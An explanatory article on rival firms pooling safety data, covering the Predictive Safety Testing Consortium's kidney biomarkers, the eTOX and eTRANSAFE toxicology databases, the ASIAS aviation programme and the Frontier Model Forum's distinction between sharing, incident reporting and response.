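# Pre-competitive safety data sharing among rival firms in pharmaceuticals, aviation and frontier AI

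## Why rival firms pool safety data and what they keep private

In pre-competitive safety data sharing, rival companies pool information about hazards but keep their prices, costs and product plans private. Drug companies have combined records of the injuries that medicines cause. US airlines send flight-recorder data and crew reports to a shared programme, which searches them for dangers common to many carriers. Since 2025, several frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have exchanged information about flaws and threats under an agreement of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

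Joint research among competitors has a longer history outside safety. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, trace the first prominent "pre-competitive" groups to the US computer industry of the 1980s, where firms cooperated under a government-backed strategy to counter foreign competition. Drug companies adopted the idea on a large scale around 2000, when drug development costs were rising and public projects had shown how much researchers could do with open genetic data.

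### The basic terms

*Pre-competitive* describes work that rivals do jointly because none expects to win customers by doing it alone. Starting in 1999, for example, ten large drug companies and several partners in the SNP Consortium paid for a public map of common variations in human DNA, which each could later use to develop its own products.

People in the drug industry use the word "pre-competitive" loosely, and Contreras and Vertinsky found no single accepted definition. The glossary of the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010) requires only that a group can reach the goal more effectively than one firm and that everyone may benefit. Janet Woodcock, then head of drug evaluation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also expected the participants to publish their results. The boundary moves too, and a Pfizer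 executive whom Contreras and Vertinsky cite thought that areas his company treated as competitive could later become shared. The label therefore depends on the firms' choices at least as much as on the data, and it has no special standing in US antitrust law.

A *consortium* is a standing group of firms, often with regulators and academics, that works under a shared agreement. The *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* describes MACUSTAR, a consortium in which Bayer, Novartis, Roche and Zeiss work with nine public and academic partners to develop better ways of measuring an eye disease in clinical trials.

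A *custodian* is a neutral body that holds or analyses rival firms' data so that the firms never see each other's raw records. The MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is the custodian for the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which pools US airline and government safety data. MITRE was neutral, but by its own account its engineers first had to convince the airlines that they could protect the data and keep it anonymous.

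*De-identification* is the removal of details that show which firm, crew or product a record came from. According to Business Aviation Insider's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), ASIAS analysts remove information that identifies an operator and then combine the records, so that nobody can attribute a published finding to one company. However, any detail they remove might have helped to explain the event.

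A *data standard* is an agreed format and vocabulary that lets records from different firms be compared. Drug companies working with the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that the FDA set up, met regularly to define the data elements they would all use when asking regulators to accept a new biological marker. *Biomedical semantics in the Semantic Web* argues that organisations in the industry have to agree on vocabularies and meanings before they can share anything useful.

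### Why one firm's records are too few

Suppose a certain dangerous event happens once in 200,000 flights, and an airline operates 100,000 flights a year. It should expect 0.5 events a year. If the events occur independently, the chance that the airline sees none in a given year is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61%. A pool covering 10 million flights should contain about 50 events, which the airline alone would need about a century to collect.

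The difference matters most when the danger changes. If a new procedure doubles the rate, the pool's yearly count rises from about 50 to about 100. Chance alone usually moves a count of 50 by only seven or so in either direction, so analysts would be very unlikely to miss the increase. The lone airline's expected count rises from 0.5 to 1, and it still has a 37% chance of a year with no events. Even an airline that records one event learns little, because at the original rate a single event in 100,000 flights would suggest a danger twice as large as the real one.

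This arithmetic holds only if every airline recognises and records the event in the same way, which a data standard is meant to ensure. The danger must also be spread across the whole pool, because a fault specific to one airline could be hidden by the average.

Small operators gain the most from pooling data, relative to their size. Mark Wulber, director of operations at a Colorado charter company, told Business Aviation Insider that even a firm with 20 aircraft and dozens of pilots would have only limited data of its own. The magazine belongs to a trade association that was urging its members to join ASIAS, but the numbers support his point. Even the largest airlines cannot study the rarest events alone. ASIAS began in October 2007 with four airlines, and MITRE later counted 46, which together flew over 99% of US airline operations.

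The problem is harder for drug companies because some medicines cause severe reactions in a tiny share of patients, often too small to show up in the trials before approval. Contreras and Vertinsky report that 28 drugs left the US market for safety reasons between 1976 and 2007. Cases of these rare reactions are scattered around the world, doctors misdiagnose them, and clinics record them inconsistently. Chemically related drugs from different companies may also cause the same reaction, so a company that studies only its own product sees only part of the pattern. BioCentury's *Unraveling the idiosyncratic* (2007) concluded that no single company could collect enough cases for a meaningful statistical analysis of one drug.

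That year a group of drug companies, with academic institutions and the FDA, began to pool cases in what became the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium. It aimed to find genetic markers that might identify patients at risk. Members agreed to publish the markers and not to patent them, though each could still patent later discoveries that the markers made possible. Contreras was legal counsel to this body and to the SNP Consortium, so he describes their design as an insider. He and Vertinsky nonetheless criticize the habit of treating anything "pre-competitive" as harmless.

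### Why firms hold back anyway

Firms need elaborate agreements to pool data even if pooling helps everyone, and a hypothetical example with two firms shows why. Suppose each firm loses 2 by contributing its data, through cleaning the records, legal review and the risk of embarrassment, and gains 3 from seeing its rival's data. A firm gains nothing from handing over its own data, because it already has them.

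| Rule of the pool | Both contribute | Only one contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 1 each | contributor −2, rival 3 | 0 each |
| Open to contributors only | 1 each | contributor −2, rival 0 | 0 each |
| Contributors only, with a market loss of 1.5 | −0.5 each | contributor −2, rival 0 | 0 each |

If a pool is open to everyone, a firm does better by holding back its data, whatever its rival does. If the rival contributes, the firm's payoff is 3 for holding back and 1 for sharing. If the rival does not contribute, the payoffs are 0 and −2. Both firms therefore hold back and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had shared.

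Once the pool is closed to non-contributors, a firm whose rival contributes does better by contributing too, earning 1 instead of 0. A firm whose rival stays out should still stay out. Mutual sharing and mutual silence are therefore both stable, meaning neither firm can gain by changing course alone, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Neither firm wants to go first, because one that shares its records and gets nothing back is left with −2.

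A custodian can remove that risk by collecting both firms' records and releasing them only when both sets have arrived. If the loss of 2 comes from disclosure, a firm that submits its data no longer risks −2, and gets 1 if its rival also submits and 0 otherwise. If the loss comes from preparing the data, the custodian cannot reverse it, and the firms would also need a binding commitment before either starts work.

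Real pools use versions of the contributors-only rule. The NBAA, the US business aviation association, tells operators that if they take part in ASIAS, they can see findings from the whole pool and compare their own operations with the rest of the industry. SEMATECH is a group that US semiconductor makers formed in 1987. Its former chair told an Institute of Medicine workshop that a member could patent an innovation from the joint work only if it shared it royalty-free with all the others.

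Each member of the SNP Consortium gained from its own contribution, which the example rules out. The ten founding drug companies reportedly paid $3 million each, even though the map was open to all and members got no early access. They were paying to create something that none of them had, and they wanted it public so that nobody could patent it and charge them for its use. By contrast, an airline that hands over last year's flight records, or a drug company that shares its file of failed compounds, already owns what it is giving away.

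A firm may also suffer a market loss when its rival learns from its data, perhaps because the rival fixes a problem sooner or avoids a dead end. If that loss is 1.5 for each firm and both contribute, each gets 3 − 2 − 1.5, or −0.5. Contributing is then no longer worthwhile, even in a closed pool with a perfect custodian. With these numbers, sharing is worthwhile only if the market loss is below 1.

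PharmTech's *Co-Opetition in Drug Development* notes that drug companies may hesitate to share insights that could help a competitor reach the market faster, and that those with strong product pipelines may be less willing to work with those whose pipelines are thin. The example does not account for this second problem because it treats the firms as equals. If one firm's data are worth 3 to its rival and the rival's data are worth only 1.5 in return, the firm with the more valuable data loses by joining on these terms.

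Firms keep information private mostly to avoid that market loss. Lawyers use the term "competitively sensitive information" for facts that could help rivals coordinate or gain an advantage, such as prices, output, costs and launch plans. A toxicity record that names the compound could reveal what a company is developing, and flight data with flight numbers could reveal how an airline runs a route. Removing those details preserves most of the safety lesson and reduces the loss. If de-identification cut the loss in the example from 1.5 to 0.5, each firm would gain 0.5 by sharing.

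Timing weakens the incentive further, since a firm gives up its 2 now and receives its 3 later. Ulrich Luhmann, who described MACUSTAR at the 2023 workshop, said the challenge was keeping companies interested in multi-year investments when their decision cycles are short.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Safety information also moves in two other ways that are easy to confuse with an exchange among rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three, and the distinction applies equally well to drugs and aircraft.

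*Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is usually voluntary, runs in several directions, and doesn't depend on a particular event. *Incident reporting* is a formal, one-way notice from a company to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The company sends it within a fixed period, usually because a law or an order requires it. *Incident response* is the work of containing an event and recovering from it, which the affected company's own staff lead while the event is still unfolding.

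If a developer discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets round its model's safeguards and warns its rivals so that they can check their own models, it is sharing information. If someone has already used the method to cause harm serious enough to meet a legal reporting threshold, the developer must report the incident to the authority. When its engineers block the accounts involved and repair the safeguard, they are responding to the incident.

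A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually falls below any legal threshold for reporting. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that overly broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage firms from volunteering early warnings. Its members have an interest in narrow duties because they are the companies that would be bound by them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, offers some outside support for keeping the two channels apart. It also considers mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a reporting system, and treats near misses as a separate design question.

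The Forum's brief argues that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. This closely fits the two-firm example, where penalties and liability raise the cost of contributing above 2 and competitive disadvantage is the market loss. The brief therefore warns against designs in which joining an exchange triggers a duty to report, because companies would respond by limiting what they share. But if sharing and reporting are kept separate, a firm could abuse the separation by describing a reportable incident as a mere exchange among colleagues. Only a reporting duty that applies whether or not the firm has told its rivals would prevent this. The Forum cannot supply one because, according to its slides for a US government workshop two days after the brief, it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

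## Drug companies testing kidney-injury markers together

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium is a group of drug companies formed in 2006 to pool evidence on better tests for organ damage, starting with the kidney. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) runs it, and the FDA and the European and Japanese drug regulators advise it. Its members look for safety biomarkers, which are measurable signs in blood, urine or tissue that a drug is harming an organ. They then ask regulators for *qualification*, the formal acceptance of a biomarker for a stated use in any company's drug development.

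An early journal summary, *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, gives the number of member companies as 16, while other accounts give 17. Sixteen is the safer figure, although it reflects membership around the time of the first kidney submission and may not match the list of founders.

### Why the older tests detect damage late

Kidneys filter the blood through microscopic structures called glomeruli. The filtered fluid then passes along fine tubes called tubules, which take back water, protein and other useful substances. Doctors usually check kidney function by measuring two waste products in the blood: creatinine, which muscles produce, and urea, which laboratories report as blood urea nitrogen (BUN). Both build up when the kidneys filter less.

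A moderate loss of kidney filtering barely shows in blood creatinine. If muscles produce creatinine at a steady rate, its level in the blood settles at that rate divided by the kidneys' clearance. A drug that cuts clearance by a fifth therefore raises creatinine by 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25), perhaps from 0.8 to 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, and a doctor would call either value normal in most adults. A drug can also injure the tubules for some time before filtering slows at all.

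FDA scientists Blank, De Felice and colleagues (2009) reviewed the consortium's first data in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* and add that the two blood tests reveal little about which part of the kidney a drug has damaged. According to C-Path's *New Biomarkers Could Improve Early Detection, Monitoring of Kidney Injury* (2025), creatinine can take several days to reach abnormal levels. A volunteer in a drug trial may have taken several more doses by then.

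The newer tests measure proteins in urine. Healthy rat kidneys make very little kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), but injured tubule cells make a lot of it and shed part of it into the urine. Clusterin also rises in response to injury. Cystatin C and β2-microglobulin are small proteins that pass through the kidney's filters. Healthy tubules reabsorb them, so they appear in urine when the tubules fail or when other proteins leaking through the filters compete with them for reabsorption.

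### Why no company could win acceptance alone

To persuade regulators to trust KIM-1, a company would have had to show that the marker rises with many different kidney poisons and stays low with harmless drugs. One firm's own compounds are too few and too alike for that. According to the journal summary, cost was also an obstacle, and many different companies held the patents and other rights connected with the markers. C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* page adds that companies used different methods for the same kind of test, which left regulators unsure which to prefer.

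Even a firm that could afford the work would have had little reason to pay for it, because once the FDA qualifies a marker, every drug developer can use it for the stated purpose without submitting the evidence again. Janet Woodcock, then at the FDA, described the result in a video: "there is really no one in charge of developing them" (quoted in Pagliarulo, 2025, *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform*).

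Qualification is therefore an odd reward for sharing, because firms that share nothing receive it too. In the previous section's two-firm example, both firms held back when the pool was open to everyone. Contributing was more attractive in the kidney case. No firm had an accepted marker, so each gained from its own contribution to the extent that it made a favourable decision more likely, as the founders of the SNP Consortium had gained from theirs. Much of the evidence also came from studies that companies had already run, which made contributing less expensive. And a firm that had invested in a particular marker wanted that one on the list. Merck, for example, had studied the protein trefoil factor-3 extensively, and it became one of the seven markers the group submitted.

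A company that used an unfamiliar marker without other firms also took a risk with its own drug. If the marker rose while creatinine stayed flat, a regulator might have asked for more studies, and nobody could have said with confidence what the rise meant. Agreeing in advance on how to interpret the marker was useful to any firm with a drug in development.

### What the companies tested and what they handed over

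The kidney group started with 22 candidate markers, but had too little data on many of them and took seven forward. Merck supplied results on KIM-1, albumin and trefoil factor-3. Novartis supplied results on KIM-1, clusterin, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin and total urinary protein. An FDA laboratory contributed further data on KIM-1.

Scientists at each site gave small groups of rats, usually four to six animals, a substance known to injure kidneys, mostly for one to three weeks. They measured the markers in urine, ran the two older tests on blood, and then examined kidney tissue under the microscope. Pathologists graded the damage from 0 (none) to 5 (massive), using a common vocabulary the companies had agreed on. The FDA laboratory's scale defined the grades differently, and the laboratory did not re-score three of its four studies in time.

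Merck tested 11 kidney poisons and nine harmless compounds, Novartis tested eight and two, and the FDA tested four kidney poisons and no harmless compounds. Only cisplatin, a cancer drug, and gentamicin, an antibiotic, were tested by all three. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) reports 43 studies: 20 from Merck, 19 from Novartis and four from the FDA.

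The consortium made its first submission to the American and European regulators on 15 June 2007 and sent eight supplements by late November, as reviewers pointed out gaps. The regulators received each site's own report, a joint summary, results for individual animals, reports on the reliability of the laboratory tests, and images of tissue slides. The joint analysis calculated accuracy separately for each site instead of merging the animals into one data set, so the rivals in effect shared a list of markers, a way of grading damage, a statistical method and the finished results.

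The companies disclosed little about their own compounds. The poisons that Blank and colleagues discuss by name are mostly well-known ones, such as cisplatin, gentamicin and mercuric chloride. Reporting that cisplatin damages kidneys reveals nothing about a company's pipeline and does not harm its reputation. One Merck compound appears only as "carbapenem A". In the consortium's later work on pancreas damage, C-Path lists the textbook toxins by name but the companies' own compounds as "proprietary drug candidates".

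The reviewers asked for a further check because the pathologists had known which dose each rat received when they graded the tissue, which could have swayed their grading, especially of slight damage. The FDA team proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and grade each other's. The consortium instead sent 256 slides from the cisplatin and gentamicin studies to an outside pathologist at SRI International, a research institute, who could check both firms' work without either firm examining the other's tissue.

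### How accurate the markers were in rats

The reviewers compared each marker with the older tests by a figure called the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a test gives a worse reading to a randomly chosen injured animal than to a randomly chosen uninjured one. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The microscope decided which animals counted as injured. The European Medicines Agency published these results for the Novartis rats:

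| Test | Tubule damage (135 injured rats, 604 controls) | Glomerulus damage (41 injured rats, 698 controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Serum creatinine | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | |
| Total protein | | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | | 0.90 |

For tubule damage, creatinine put about 28 of every 100 random pairs in the wrong order, and KIM-1 about 11. Creatinine was hardly better than chance for damage to the filters, although that result rests on only 41 injured animals. In Merck's rats, KIM-1 and albumin outperformed both older tests, but trefoil factor-3 did not, and the consortium claimed only that it "added information". When Novartis counted any change to the tubules as damage, KIM-1 and clusterin scored only slightly above the older tests, but the gap was wider for the death or degeneration of tubule cells.

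The consortium wanted to leave out of the analysis any rats that had received a poison but whose tissue looked normal. It argued that a raised marker in such an animal might be an early warning, or that the damage might lie outside the single slice of kidney that the pathologist had examined. The FDA reviewers kept these animals in and counted a raised marker as a false alarm, because nobody had shown that such readings predicted later damage. The figures in the table follow this stricter rule. If the consortium was right, the rule understates the markers' accuracy. But the main promise of the new tests was that they would detect injury earlier than other methods, and a study that uses visible injury as its standard can't confirm that.

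The European regulator also pointed out that the companies had often collected the data retrospectively and had too little evidence on whether the markers fall again as the kidney recovers. Blank and colleagues noted that the two companies had never measured KIM-1 in portions of the same urine samples, so nobody knew how closely their laboratories' results agreed.

In a letter dated 14 April 2008, the FDA (2008) accepted all seven markers for voluntary use in rat safety studies, alongside the older tests and examination of tissue under the microscope. It declined to qualify them for routine monitoring of people. The European regulator reached much the same position, and Japan's regulator also qualified the seven. While the review was under way, C-Path's chief executive, Raymond Woosley, described the markers as "far more sensitive" than the existing ones, according to Pink Sheet's *Biomarker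 qualification*. The FDA said only that some of them did better, on a limited number of compounds.

The FDA was not a fully independent judge. Its laboratory had contributed data, and Woodcock, who signed the letter, had called the consortium a "shining example" at its launch. Still, her reviewers published many pages of criticism and accepted far less than the consortium had claimed.

### From rats to volunteers

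The next step took ten years. To gather human evidence, the consortium joined a project of the Biomarkers Consortium, run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a non-profit that brings public and private funders together. Fierce Biotech's *The FNIH Biomarkers Consortium Launches Project to Improve Diagnosis of Kidney Injury* reported that Frank Sistare of Merck would lead the project and that C-Path would supply a database, a store of samples and data from healthy volunteers.

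*Urinary Kidney Injury Biomarker Profiles in Healthy Individuals* (2025) describes the design of the two studies that provided the evidence. In one, healthy volunteers gave three morning urine samples over four weeks, which showed how much the markers normally vary. In the other, patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, had surgery in which doctors put cisplatin directly into the chest. They gave samples before the operation, at 4, 8 and 12 hours after it, and then daily for six days. The researchers therefore knew when the injury began, but surgery can itself harm the kidneys by reducing their blood supply, so a rise in these patients' markers need not come from the drug alone.

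The FDA's clinical reviewers date the first submission of these data to 27 July 2015. The final package followed in January 2018, and the FDA's *Qualification Determination Letter* (2018) is dated 15 August 2018. BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) reported the decision as the first of its kind.

The FDA qualified a single score that combines six urine markers: clusterin, cystatin C, KIM-1, osteopontin, neutrophil gelatinase-associated lipocalin (NGAL) and an enzyme called NAG. Only the first three had been among the seven rat markers. The score is the geometric mean of the six markers' fold changes (the sixth root of their product). It rises by 30% if all six markers rise by 30%, or if one rises to almost five times its starting level while the others stay flat, because 1.3<sup>6</sup> is about 4.8. The score therefore smooths out a stray reading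 in one marker, but it could also dilute the signal from a real injury that affects only one or two.

Researchers may use the score only in phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, with healthy volunteers. They must already have reason to fear tubule damage, and they must use the score alongside the traditional measures. The score describes a group of volunteers who received the same dose, so doctors can't use it to decide whether one particular volunteer should stop taking the drug.

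### The panel for individual patients

C-Path and the FNIH project have tried to remove that last restriction with a second panel. It has eight markers, the same six plus albumin and total protein, though some accounts say it has only six. It would cover patients with normal kidney function as well as healthy volunteers, and researchers could use it to make decisions about individuals. C-Path's *FDA Accepts Qualification Plan for Urine Biomarker Panel* lists Amgen, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Pfizer among the project's funders.

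The partners submitted a plan on 20 September 2022. The FDA received a revised version in May 2024 and accepted the plan on 6 December 2024. Acceptance means only that the partners may go on to assemble the full evidence.

FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024) contains 15 numbered comments, most of them requests for further evidence or explanation, and several concern the laboratory tests. Albumin in a urine sample distorted the KIM-1 reading by 64% when KIM-1 was low and by 27% when it was high. The partners had found that clusterin keeps in a freezer for only three months and osteopontin for 12, yet they had stored samples for the confirming study for up to 46 and 45 months, respectively. They had checked only two drugs, cisplatin and tobramycin, for interference with the tests. Asked how they chose these, they answered that it was "unclear if a risk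 analysis was performed". The FDA also could not see how the planned analysis would show that the markers detect injury earlier than the older tests do.

Errors of this kind matter more for individuals than for groups. If each reading has a random error of 30%, the average over 12 volunteers has an error of about 30%/√12, or 9%, but a decision about one volunteer is subject to the full 30%. Averaging doesn't reduce the error from decay in the freezer, which shifts every old sample in the same direction.

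C-Path said the partners would submit the full package in mid-2025. As of July 2026, C-Path's page still described them as invited to submit one and recorded no submission. The partners have not publicly explained the delay, though the FDA's list of requests is a plausible reason.

### Use in clinical trials since 2018

The main evidence on uptake comes from the consortium. C-Path (2026) announced a paper by scientists from Genentech, Merck and C-Path, which found that more trials on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov had named these markers in advance as safety measures since the 2018 decision. The announcement doesn't include the number of trials, so the rise could be small. The paper also collects cases in which companies used the markers to choose doses or decide whether to continue with a drug. Consortium members have an interest in reporting such cases, and firms seldom publish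 cases where a test did not help.

*Qualified kidney injury biomarkers demonstrate value during early clinical drug development* describes a Pfizer trial in detail. The candidate drug had damaged kidney tubules in rats, the kind of prior concern the FDA requires. Pfizer then gave it to 12 healthy volunteers, and at a dose of 100 milligrams the six-marker score was about 30% higher than with a placebo. The researchers took this as evidence of kidney injury. The trial shows that companies can use the method as the FDA intended, but one trial isn't enough to tell how often a raised score is a false alarm.

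The markers have been even slower to enter ordinary medicine. Woosley had said that the companies wanted them "used in medicine", and according to a trade report soon after the 2008 decisions, the companies were midway through writing a clinical trial protocol. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 clinical review, finds that doctors have yet to adopt such markers widely, that many places do not offer the tests, and that no large study has validated them in cancer patients.

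### Three qualifications in twenty years

C-Path's page lists three FDA qualifications for the consortium: the rat markers, the six-marker score and a liver enzyme called glutamate dehydrogenase. Standard liver test results also rise when muscle breaks down, so doctors can't easily tell whether a drug is harming the liver of a patient with muscular dystrophy. Glutamate dehydrogenase helps because it comes mainly from the liver. The FDA qualified no markers between 2018 and early November 2025, so its decision on the enzyme must be recent.

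The page also lists several "letters of support" for markers of damage to muscle, blood vessels, the pancreas and other organs. A regulator uses these letters to encourage further study of a marker without accepting it, so they do not count as qualifications. C-Path says members have shared data from more than 90 animal studies and more than ten clinical ones to support this work. If that total includes the first kidney submission, the 43 studies from 2007 make up nearly half of the animal studies.

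The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program had produced only 11 qualified biomarkers as of 1 January 2026, with 63 projects still in development, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. The consortium's three are a large share of that total, and its first success came about two years after its launch.

Both the FDA and developers were responsible for the slow pace. Pagliarulo reports an analysis by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants more money for the programme. It found that the FDA typically took more than twice its target times of three months to review an opening letter and six months to review a plan. Developers took a median of more than two and a half years to write a plan. The kidney partners also had delays that the FDA could not have prevented, because in 2024 they could not show that their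 own stored samples were sound.

It is hard to say whether the companies would have won acceptance for their markers faster without the consortium. The FDA can also accept a marker while reviewing a particular drug, or once scientific opinion has settled, and Blank and colleagues thought waiting for scientific opinion to settle was slow and unreliable. The companies quickly obtained an accepted rat test, using data they largely already had. A limited human test took them a decade and required new studies that no single firm owned and that several had to pay for.

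Membership has shrunk. C-Path's page now lists five companies: Roche, Genentech (which Roche owns), Merck, Sarepta and Johnson & Johnson. Mergers and changes of priority may explain part of the fall, and some firms not on the current list, such as Pfizer and AstraZeneca, have supported the FNIH project. But because the benefits are open to every company, members have little reason to keep paying once regulators have accepted the first markers.

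Qualification also does not require a company to share what it learns by using a marker. In May 2026 the FDA opened a pilot project on kidney injury that builds on a data repository at C-Path. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* reports that the agency asked companies and academics for de-identified human data on the same six markers, including results they had generated but never submitted, and asked what was stopping them from sharing.

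## Pooled animal toxicology data and the shared formats behind it

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it doses rats, and usually a second species such as dogs, and examines their organs for damage. Many drugs go no further, and the reports on them stay in the company's archive. Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014), in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*, give two reasons why companies rarely publish these reports. Compounds closely related to a failed one may still be in development, and journals have little interest in routine toxicology. The kidney consortium mostly pooled results for well-known poisons, whereas the archives hold more sensitive data on the injuries that companies' own drugs caused.

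### One finding in two vocabularies

Even if every company had opened its archive, a toxicologist could not have searched the reports together. Suppose two companies each test a drug that blocks the same target in the body. Each gives its drug to ten rats and leaves ten others untreated. Both drugs enlarge some liver cells, but the laboratories write this up in their own words:

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Shared vocabulary |
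|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | liver | hepatic tissue | liver |
| Finding | centrilobular hepatocyte hypertrophy | enlarged cells around central veins | hypertrophy, liver cell, centrilobular |
| Severity | slight | grade 2 of 5 | unclear until someone compares the scales |
| Treated rats affected | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 20 |
| Untreated rats affected | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |

A search for "hypertrophy" finds the three affected rats at the first laboratory but misses the four at the second, which used a different phrase, so the second drug seems to spare the liver. Neither laboratory's result is conclusive alone. If three of the first laboratory's 20 rats were going to develop enlarged cells whatever they received, chance would put all three in the treated group about 11% of the time. The figure for the second laboratory's four rats is about 4%. Chance would produce both results only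 about once in 220 tries, which is good evidence that the drugs share an effect. Researchers can combine the results this way only if they know that the two phrases mean the same thing.

eTOX, the first project to pool the companies' archives, drew on reports by hundreds of pathologists at 13 companies, who often described the same finding in different words. Its staff copied each term exactly as written, and specialists then matched the terms to a common list. By March 2014, Briggs and colleagues had 18,808 synonyms for 848 preferred terms, or about 22 ways of writing each finding. Pathologists from four companies met every two weeks to continue the work, but a release the following month still covered only 67% of the microscope findings.

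A common list can't settle every difference. In the invented case, nobody can tell from the words alone whether "slight" equals grade 2. The FDA's laboratory had a similar problem with its grades in the kidney study.

### Copying the archives by hand

eTOX began in January 2010 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's federation. The companies included AstraZeneca, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, Pfizer and Roche, and total funding over seven years was to reach €18.7 million.

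Most of the reports existed only on paper or as scanned pages. Each company's lawyers had to clear a report before someone extracted the results by hand. According to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, some companies required approval for every report, even when they had already shared the compound's structure.

The custodian was Lhasa Limited, a British not-for-profit that already had long experience of handling companies' confidential chemical data. The partners called it the "honest broker". It was independent of any single firm but not of the industry, because several contributing companies were also Lhasa members and helped to fund it.

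Lhasa kept the data in tiers. Anyone could see the public data, which the project had collected from open sources. All eTOX participants could see the "non-confidential shared" data. Only the owner and Lhasa could see the "confidential shared" data, except that a team building prediction software could see it after signing a secrecy agreement with the owner. Companies kept a fourth category in-house and could use it to check the software's predictions.

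A company could also share a study's results while withholding the drug's chemical structure. In the April 2014 release, 477 of the 1,214 compounds (39%) appeared in this masked form.

The final database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021). The budget works out at about €2,300 per study, although it also paid for the prediction software.

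With the pooled data, researchers could answer questions that Briggs and colleagues say had previously seemed impossible, such as how often a standard blood test reveals liver damage in animals. The test measures alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells into the blood. Of 341 compounds that caused liver changes visible under the microscope, only 135, or 40%, also changed ALT. Counting a change in either ALT or a second enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, raised the share to 48%. The most common liver finding was enlarged cells, which can be a harmless adaptation to a drug, so some of the apparent misses may not matter.

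Briggs and colleagues also describe how the database helped a drug project. Two candidate drugs had lowered red blood cell counts in rats, and chemists suspected benzoic acid, a fragment both molecules contained. In the database, 18% of compounds with the fragment had caused blood changes, against 26% of all compounds, and the team took this as evidence that the fragment was not the cause. But only 1.1% of the compounds, 13 at most, contained benzoic acid, so the 18% represents two or three compounds, too few to rule the fragment out.

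Their second search was more useful. It found 20 compounds with the same pattern of blood changes, two of which resembled the candidates and acted on a related target. One had also caused the pattern in dogs. This suggested that blocking the target was to blame and that redesigning the molecule might not help. The team could learn this without testing more animals only because the owner had disclosed the structures and the target, the details companies most want to mask.

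### Whether the format or the pool came first

The US format for animal data, the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data (SEND), is older than any of these pools. *Standardization Initiatives in the (eco)toxicogenomics Domain*, a 2004 review, describes SEND as the joint work of drug companies, contract laboratories, software developers and the FDA, who designed it for sending animal data to a regulator. SEND records results for each animal, with separate tables for data such as body weight and laboratory tests, and a fixed vocabulary for entries such as species and organs.

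eTOX started without SEND and built its own vocabulary, though its staff designed this with SEND in mind. A shared format is therefore not strictly necessary before rivals begin to pool. eTOX paid for the lack of one with years of copying and matching, and it lost detail as well, because for measurements such as blood tests and organ weights it stored only the average for each group of animals.

The FDA's drug centre has required SEND in submissions since December 2016, and its centre for biological products since March 2023, according to *sendigR*, a paper on software for searching such data. In the two-firm example, part of the work of contributing was cleaning the data. The requirement means a company now has to do much of that work for the FDA whether or not it joins a pool.

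eTRANSAFE, the successor to eTOX, built its animal database around SEND, again with Lhasa as custodian. By the project's midpoint, companies were donating studies considerably faster than they had to eTOX. SEND probably helped, but so did the contracts, methods and trust left by eTOX. Pognan and colleagues do not separate these causes.

The mandate applied to new submissions but not to old archives. It gave the FDA's drug centre more than 10,000 SEND data sets from competing firms, a collection no company has. TransCelerate, a non-profit group of drug companies, says on its *Toxicology & Background Control Data Sharing Initiative* page that regulators tend to have a better view of the data than companies do. RAPS's *FDA and BioCelerate Join Forces* reported that TransCelerate's offshoot BioCelerate, which focuses on research before human trials, set up a joint working group with the FDA on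 how to analyse the data sets.

A common format has not made the studies fully comparable. *sendigR* reports that companies' inconsistent use of the standard still prevents analysis across studies. SEND also leaves out the drug's chemical structure and the study director's conclusions. For example, the data can show that treated rats had heavier livers, but not whether the study director attributed this to the drug. The eTRANSAFE partners proposed an extra table for these conclusions and began training software to extract them from written reports, using 181 reports that 13 toxicologists had helped to annotate.

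### Studies that companies donated but would not share

Although companies were donating data to Lhasa's database faster, by the midpoint of eTRANSAFE they had classified 91% of what they had donated as not for sharing, even with the other partners. The shared format had made contributing easier but had done little to reduce the loss firms fear if competitors learn from their data.

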